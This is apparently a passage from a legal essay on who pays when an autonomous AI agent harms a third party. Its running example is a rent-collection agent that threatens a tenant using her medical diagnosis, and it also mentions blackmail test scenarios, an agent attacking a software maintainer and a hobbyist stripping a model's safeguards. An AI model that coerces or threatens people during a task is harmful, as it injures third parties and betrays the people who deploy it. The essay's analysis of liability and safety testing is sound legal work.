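Companies that sell shares to the public must describe the risks. Anthropic's filing, which it made public on October 26, 2026, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to them, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). One risk is that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

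In the filing, Anthropic also told investors that agents acting for users could expose it to large and unpredictable claims, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. It said it was unclear who would be responsible for agents' actions and how far its contracts would protect it. Those contracts would not bind the tenant, though they might determine whether Anthropic or a customer ultimately pays.

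If an Anthropic model had threatened her, she could quote the filing as the company's own statement. Anthropic would then find it very hard to say that nobody expected agents to cause harm independently. But the filing would prove little about blackmail in particular. Securities law encourages companies to list every risk they can think of, because investors can sue over one they left out. A jury should give more weight to a system card that reports a specific test of a specific model.

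### Whether liability discourages testing

Rane thinks developers have little incentive to look for harmful behavior in their models, because testing may create evidence against them. If tests mainly help plaintiffs, developers might run fewer of them or keep the results vague.

Whether this happens depends on how the law treats ignorance. In the earlier example, a laboratory's model has an even chance of causing $5 million of harm a year. A $200,000 study would reveal whether it does, and if it does, a $2 million precaution would be worthwhile. The table shows the laboratory's expected annual cost, assuming that every victim of a careless laboratory recovers in full.

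| What the laboratory does | If it is liable only for dangers it knew about | If it is also liable for dangers it should have known about |
|---|---|---|
| Never runs the study | $0 | $2.5 million |
| Runs it and takes the precaution if needed | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Runs it and ignores the result | $2.7 million | $2.7 million |

Failing to test can itself be careless under the ordinary negligence standard and under *Borel*, so the cheapest choice for a developer is to run the study and act on the results. If only actual knowledge counted, developers would have a financial reason not to test.

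But the figures in the second column are too optimistic for coercion, because many victims cannot recover for distress or lost money, and some never learn whose model threatened them. If victims recover less than 48% of the harm, skipping the study is again cheaper than running it. The fear that liability will discourage testing is therefore partly justified, but the cause is weak liability for the harm, not the use of tests as evidence. Keeping the tests from plaintiffs would not fix that.

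A few courts have recognized a privilege that protects candid internal reviews from disclosure, mainly in hospitals. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to extend it to a shipping company's routine safety reviews, because it thought companies had enough other reasons to conduct them, including the wish to avoid lawsuits. An AI laboratory has similar reasons to test its models, because customers do not want agents that blackmail people.

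Publication is a separate decision, since a court can order a laboratory to hand over tests it never published. Publishing helps the laboratory by warning the firms that build on the model, which may shift some responsibility to them, and by making it harder for a plaintiff to allege concealment. Rane's proposal would add a stronger incentive to publish. Courts would presume that AI behavior is less predictable than human behavior, and a developer could rebut this by publishing a full account of how its model behaves, with data outsiders can check and independent tests on a representative sample of real uses. This would also encourage more realistic tests, because a blackmail scenario set in an invented company would not count as a representative sample of rent collection.

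### Whether breaking a disclosure law helps the tenant

Some disclosure is now mandatory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models before release and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, but its audits begin in 2028.

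These laws make it harder to avoid liability by staying silent, but they focus on catastrophes. SB 53 concerns risks such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A laboratory could comply with these laws without publishing how often its model threatens debtors.

Because of the same limit, the tenant would find it hard to use a breach of these laws. In many states, breaking a safety statute counts as negligence in itself, or creates a presumption of it, but only if the legislature meant to prevent that kind of harm to that kind of person. In *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a storm washed a farmer's sheep off a ship that lacked the pens the law required. The farmer lost because the law required pens to stop disease from spreading, not to keep sheep on board. A tenant who sued over a missing report on catastrophic risk would face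 the same objection. She would also have to show that the report would have led someone to prevent the threat.

The plaintiff cannot collect civil penalties under SB 53, because only California's attorney general can seek them. She might try the Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs sue over some breaches of other statutes, but she would have to show that she lost money or property. Even then, she could get only an injunction or the return of money the defendant took from her, not damages for distress or a lost job.

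The documents these laws produce may be more useful to her than the breaches. If a laboratory's published framework promises to monitor its models for manipulation and the laboratory never does, she can show the jury both the promise and the failure. Courts usually treat a company's own rules as evidence of reasonable care but not as the legal standard. Otherwise, a company that set itself high standards would be worse off than one that set none.

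## How courts would divide the loss

If the tenant wins against more than one defendant, the jury usually assigns each a percentage of the fault, a method called comparative fault. Under the American Law Institute's 2000 Restatement on the subject, jurors consider how each party behaved, including how aware it was of the risk, and how closely its conduct is connected with the harm. The agent gets no percentage, so jurors who mostly blame it still have to divide the whole loss among the people and companies behind it.

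In most states, the tenant's own carelessness would reduce her award, and in a few it would end her claim. The defendants would struggle to show that she was careless, because owing rent isn't carelessness about one's own safety, and she disclosed her diagnosis only to ask for more time.

### Facts that move each share

Yao would have courts classify each harmful step separately, and the tenant's case has three. The agent found the diagnosis because the manager had connected the whole mailbox, following the prompt on the software firm's setup screen. It wrote a threat partly because of how the laboratory had trained the model. It sent the threat because nobody had added a check between drafting and sending. Mukherjee and Chang propose mapping such links in a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved. The graph could show jurors who influenced each step, but the jurors would still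 have to choose the percentages.

The table gives three versions of the case, with invented percentages.

| What each party did | Laboratory | Software firm | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Untreated model.** The laboratory's tests showed threats, but it neither retrained the model nor warned anyone. The firm asked for the whole mailbox and added no filter. The manager accepted the default settings. | 50% | 40% | 10% |
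| **Filter switched off.** The laboratory retrained the model, warned the firm in writing and supplied a filter. The firm switched the filter off because it blocked some reminders. The manager accepted the default settings. | 15% | 75% | 10% |
| **Complaints ignored.** The laboratory did the same, and the firm kept the filter, limited the agent to payment records and required approval of each message. The manager overrode all three safeguards and ignored two tenants' complaints. | 5% | 15% | 80% |

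The laboratory bears the largest share of the loss when it alone knew of the danger and could have removed it through training. A warning reduces that share only if the firm could act on it, for example by using a working filter supplied with the warning. A firm that switches the filter off, as AISI deliberately did with the developers' filters for its July test, takes on much of the risk the filter covered.

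The firm is still responsible for 15% in the last version because it let customers remove every safeguard. Yao accepts that an informed and specific choice to run an agent without approval can increase the user's share of the fault. But permission to "send replies autonomously" would not cover false accusations against a stranger, and one prompt during setup does little to shift fault to the user when the agent runs for weeks. The firm would have a better defense if its software had warned the manager about threats when the manager turned approval off.

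FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has asked whether an innocent user should be responsible when a tool behaves unexpectedly, according to Free Press Journal. The manager who accepted the default settings is close to being such a user, unlike the manager who ignored two complaints.

### When one defendant cannot pay

Suppose the threat made the tenant ill and caused her to lose a job, and the jury values her loss at $200,000. That total includes $80,000 in economic loss, such as wages and medical bills, and $120,000 in non-economic loss, such as distress and humiliation. The jury divides the fault as in the case of the untreated model, but the software firm is insolvent and pays nothing.

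Some states use several liability, under which each defendant owes only its own share. Others use joint and several liability, which lets her collect the whole sum from any defendant. California mixes the two. Under California Civil Code section 1431.2, liability for non-economic loss is several only, while liability for economic loss remains joint. She would recover:

- Several liability: (50% + 10%) × $200,000 = $120,000
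- Joint and several liability: $200,000
- California's mixed rule: $80,000 + (50% + 10%) × $120,000 = $80,000 + $72,000 = $152,000

A defendant that pays more than its share can normally seek contribution from the others. The next table assumes that the laboratory and the manager split any amount they must pay on the firm's behalf five to one, in proportion to their fault.

| Rule | Laboratory pays | Manager pays | Tenant recovers | Tenant goes without |
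|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | $100,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 | $80,000 |
| Joint and several | $166,667 | $33,333 | $200,000 | $0 |
| California | $126,667 | $25,333 | $152,000 | $48,000 |

California's voters adopted the mixed rule in June 1986. In section 1431.1 of the Civil Code, they called joint and several liability "the deep pocket rule" and blamed it for threatening local governments with bankruptcy. Somebody has to bear the insolvent firm's share, and although it seems harsh to make a laboratory pay for another company's fault, the tenant did nothing wrong. The laboratory also chose to do business with the firm and, unlike the tenant, could have asked for proof of the firm's ability to pay claims.

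In New York personal injury cases, a defendant with 50% or less of the fault generally owes only its own share of the non-economic loss, while one with more than 50% can owe all of it. If the jury raised the laboratory's share from 50% to 51%, the tenant could therefore recover $200,000 instead of $152,000.

She recovers least when the insolvent party is also the one most at fault. If the firm had switched off the filter and bore 75% of the fault, she would recover only $50,000 under several liability and $110,000 in California. She would be safer in Europe, where the EU's product liability directive and data protection law both let a victim collect the whole loss from any company liable for it. English law generally does the same.

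### When California's mixed rule does not apply

The California rule covers suits for personal injury, property damage or wrongful death. The tenant might argue that a suit over privacy alone is none of these, but the statute's definition of non-economic loss includes humiliation and injury to reputation, which suggests its drafters had such injuries in mind.

The rule does not reduce what an intentional wrongdoer owes. In the California Supreme Court's *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020), officers pinned a man to the ground and he died ten days later. The jury found that one officer had committed battery and was 20% responsible, yet he owed the entire non-economic award. If the property manager had read the threat and knowingly used it to get the rent, he or she could likewise owe all $120,000 despite a small share of the fault. A careless defendant can still subtract an intentional wrongdoer's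 share under a 1991 California Court of Appeal decision, so the laboratory would benefit from proving that the manager knowingly used the threat.

Vicarious liability is another exception, as the California Court of Appeal explained in *Markow v. Rosner* (2016). An employer owes whatever its employee owes, with no separate share of its own. This rule would be awkward to apply to software, because a court would first have to decide what share the AI agent would have had if it were a person.

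The most useful exception for the tenant concerns defective products. In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997), a California appeals court refused to let a bicycle company reduce its liability for non-economic loss by blaming the maker of the bicycle's defective fork. Companies that supply the same defective product remain jointly liable for all the harm it causes. If the tenant proved that the agent was a defective product because of the laboratory's model, the laboratory would probably have to cover the insolvent firm's share of her distress as well as its own:

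$80,000 + 90% × $120,000 + 10% × $120,000 = $200,000

On these figures, a product claim is worth $48,000 more than a negligence claim, if the court accepts that the agent is a product.

### Contracts that move the loss

The companies can agree among themselves who finally pays. A disclaimer withdraws promises about a product, and a liability cap limits what a customer can recover. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability, and it may be triggered when a customer breaks the rules in a usage policy.

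OpenAI's consumer terms have capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the customer's payments over the past year. Its usage policies of October 2025 prohibited threats, intimidation and automating high-stakes housing decisions without human review. Developers take on some of their customers' risks. In 2023, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over their models' output, but those promises would not help a software firm whose agent had blackmailed someone.

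According to Free Press Journal, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its liability caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what autonomous agents do. The company also says it is uncertain when an agent's action can legally bind the person or organization that deployed it.

An indemnity is worth only what the party that gave it can pay. The software firm may have promised to cover all claims against the laboratory, but if the firm is insolvent, the laboratory pays the tenant and recovers little or nothing. A cap on the firm's liability can hurt the manager just as much. Suppose the firm is solvent and four times as much at fault as the manager, but the subscription contract caps its liability at a year's fees of $1,200. If the manager pays the tenant's whole economic loss of $80,000 and the cap covers claims for contribution, the manager can recover only $1,200 from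 the firm.

Courts usually require clear wording before they enforce a contract term that makes one company pay for another's carelessness. California law bars a company from using a contract to excuse its own fraud or willful injury, and the state's highest court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that this rule also covers caps on damages.

None of these contracts limits the tenant's claim, because a contract binds only those who agree to it. If the manager added a waiver to her lease, California law would void any part in which she gave up the landlord's legal duty to take care to prevent personal injury. The EU's product liability directive likewise prevents companies from using a contract to limit the rights it gives an injured person.

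The contracts may still affect her case as evidence. If the laboratory's policy required human review and the firm ignored it, the policy counts as a warning and shifts fault to the firm. The policy would help the laboratory less if the laboratory knew the firm was breaking the rule and kept selling it access.

### When nobody can find the operator

Unlike the tenant, who knows who manages her building, the victim of a hobbyist's agent may have only an account name. In the United States, that victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order websites and email providers to identify the person. If the agent used a commercial model, the laboratory may have the hobbyist's billing records. Courts also protect anonymous speakers. In *Krinsky v. Doe 6* (2008), a California appeals court required a plaintiff to produce evidence for her libel claim before she could identify her critic.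 A victim who has a threatening email could probably meet that standard. English courts can also order a company to identify a wrongdoer if the company was involved in the wrong, even innocently.

If the operator cannot be found, the operator's share of the fault can still reduce the award. In *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992), the California Supreme Court decided that a manufacturer did not owe the part of a worker's non-economic loss attributable to his employer, even though the worker had no right to sue the employer. A defendant that blames an absent person must prove that person's fault. Suppose an anonymous hobbyist removed every safeguard and was 80% at fault for a $200,000 loss like the tenant's. Even if the laboratory and software firm were solvent, the victim would recover $40,000 under several liability and $104,000 in California.

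An open-weight model makes it harder to find the person who deployed the agent. A hobbyist can run the model at home, so no lab has billing records or logs showing who used it. If the hobbyist retrained the model to remove its restraint, most of the fault shifts to the hobbyist, even if nobody can find them.

Open weights do give the victim one advantage, because an expert can download the same model and test it without the laboratory's cooperation, even years later. But the victim still has to know which model it was and whether anyone had changed it.

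### When nobody knows which model wrote the threat

Some agents switch between models from several companies, as the one that attacked the matplotlib maintainer did. Suppose that the rent-collection agent divided its messages equally among models from laboratories A, B and C, and that nobody recorded which model wrote which message. The models from A and B threaten someone in one message in 10,000, and C's in one in 100,000. For every ten threats from A's model, there are ten from B's and one from C's, so the chance of having written the threat to the tenant is 10/21, or 47.6%, for A's model, the same for B's, and 4.8% for C's. Because none of these chances exceeds 50%, the tenant cannot show that any one laboratory was probably responsible.

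Under *Summers v. Tice* (1948), an injured person may recover without proving which of two careless defendants caused the injury. Two hunters carelessly fired toward a companion, and a pellet from one of the guns hit him in the eye. The companion could not tell which hunter had shot him. California's highest court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that the pellet was not his, a rule lawyers call alternative liability.

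The tenant's case fits this rule if A and B were both careless. Each exposed her to a risk, since either model might have handled her file, and there is a 95.2% chance that one of them wrote the threat. C could avoid liability by showing that it was careful or that its model was very unlikely to be the source. But if only A had been careless, the tenant could not rely on *Summers*, because the message more likely than not came from a careful laboratory's model.

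Unlike the hunters, a laboratory may be able to search its own records for the exact words of the threat. The rule gives it a strong reason to look, because it must pay unless it clears itself. The victim's lawyer would need to act quickly, since laboratories often delete customers' data after a set period.

Market-share liability suits cases with too many possible culprits for the rule in *Summers*. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women developed cancer or other diseases because their mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy. Many companies had made it to the same formula, and decades later few daughters could identify the manufacturer. California's highest court let them recover from each company in proportion to its share of the market, unless the company proved that it had not made the drug the plaintiff's mother took. Across many cases, each company would pay for roughly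 the harm it had caused.

Market-share liability is a poor fit for language models, because one model may be far more dangerous than another. In *Skipworth v. Lead Industries Association* (1997), Pennsylvania's highest court refused to apply it to lead paint, partly because the pigments differed in toxicity. AI models seem to differ in danger at least as much, judging by AISI's simulated exercises. The table shows two ways to divide $100,000, the laboratories' half of the tenant's loss.

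| Laboratory | Share of messages | Chance that its model wrote the threat | Payment by share of messages | Payment by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One third | 47.6% | $33,333 | $47,619 |
| B | One third | 47.6% | $33,333 | $47,619 |
| C | One third | 4.8% | $33,333 | $4,762 |

If courts divide the loss by how much each model was used, the safest laboratory pays seven times what its risk justifies. Dividing it by each model's risk is fairer, but that requires reliable figures for how often every model makes threats, and no American court has clearly adopted such a rule for AI. The tenant may not need either method. She can sue the software firm without identifying the model, because the firm chose to rotate among models and kept no record of which one was in use. That choice could be careless, since it made complaints impossible to trace to the model that caused them.

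### Insurance

A small defendant's ability to pay often depends on its insurance. Many businesses have commercial general liability (CGL) insurance, which covers accidental injuries and certain other wrongs, including defamation and some invasions of privacy. A property manager might file a claim under it if the tenant sued. But the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, now offers an exclusion for generative AI. Rosanes (2026) warns in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that businesses may have coverage gaps their brokers have not noticed. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counts 2,369 records of such exclusions in force and finds no replacement coverage from a state-licensed ("admitted") insurer.

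The software firm would more likely rely on errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading to these policies too, and that most clients have not checked theirs. Other insurers are adding AI coverage. Yao cites HSB, part of the insurer Munich Re, which introduced AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026.

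Broad exclusions may also catch claims in which AI played a minor part. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said such exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). For example, if a chatbot drafted the rent reminder and an employee added the threat, the manager and the insurer could spend months arguing over whether the claim arose from AI.

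Insurance also affects what the tenant should try to prove. California does not let insurers cover a policyholder's willful acts. If she proves that the manager knowingly used the threat, the manager is liable for her entire non-economic loss but may lose insurance coverage for it. If the manager has few assets, she could collect more by proving carelessness instead.

Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Insurance can also fall short for less extreme losses. Semafor reported in 2025 that Anthropic would pay part of its $1.5 billion settlement with authors from its own funds. A leading laboratory can pay a $200,000 judgment without insurance, so the gap in coverage matters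 more to the tenant if the software firm is a start-up.

The insurance market may take years to adapt. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. Even then, insurers had no good way to verify their clients' security, so they could price the risk but do little to reduce it. The think tank proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modeled on aviation's reporting system. Yao suggests that insurers charge less for agents that ask before taking risky steps and keep full logs.

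Laboratories could act sooner by requiring firms that build on their models to carry insurance covering AI claims, much as property owners require building contractors to be insured. In the worked example, a policy that paid the insolvent firm's share would be worth $48,000 to the tenant in California and $80,000 in a state with several liability.
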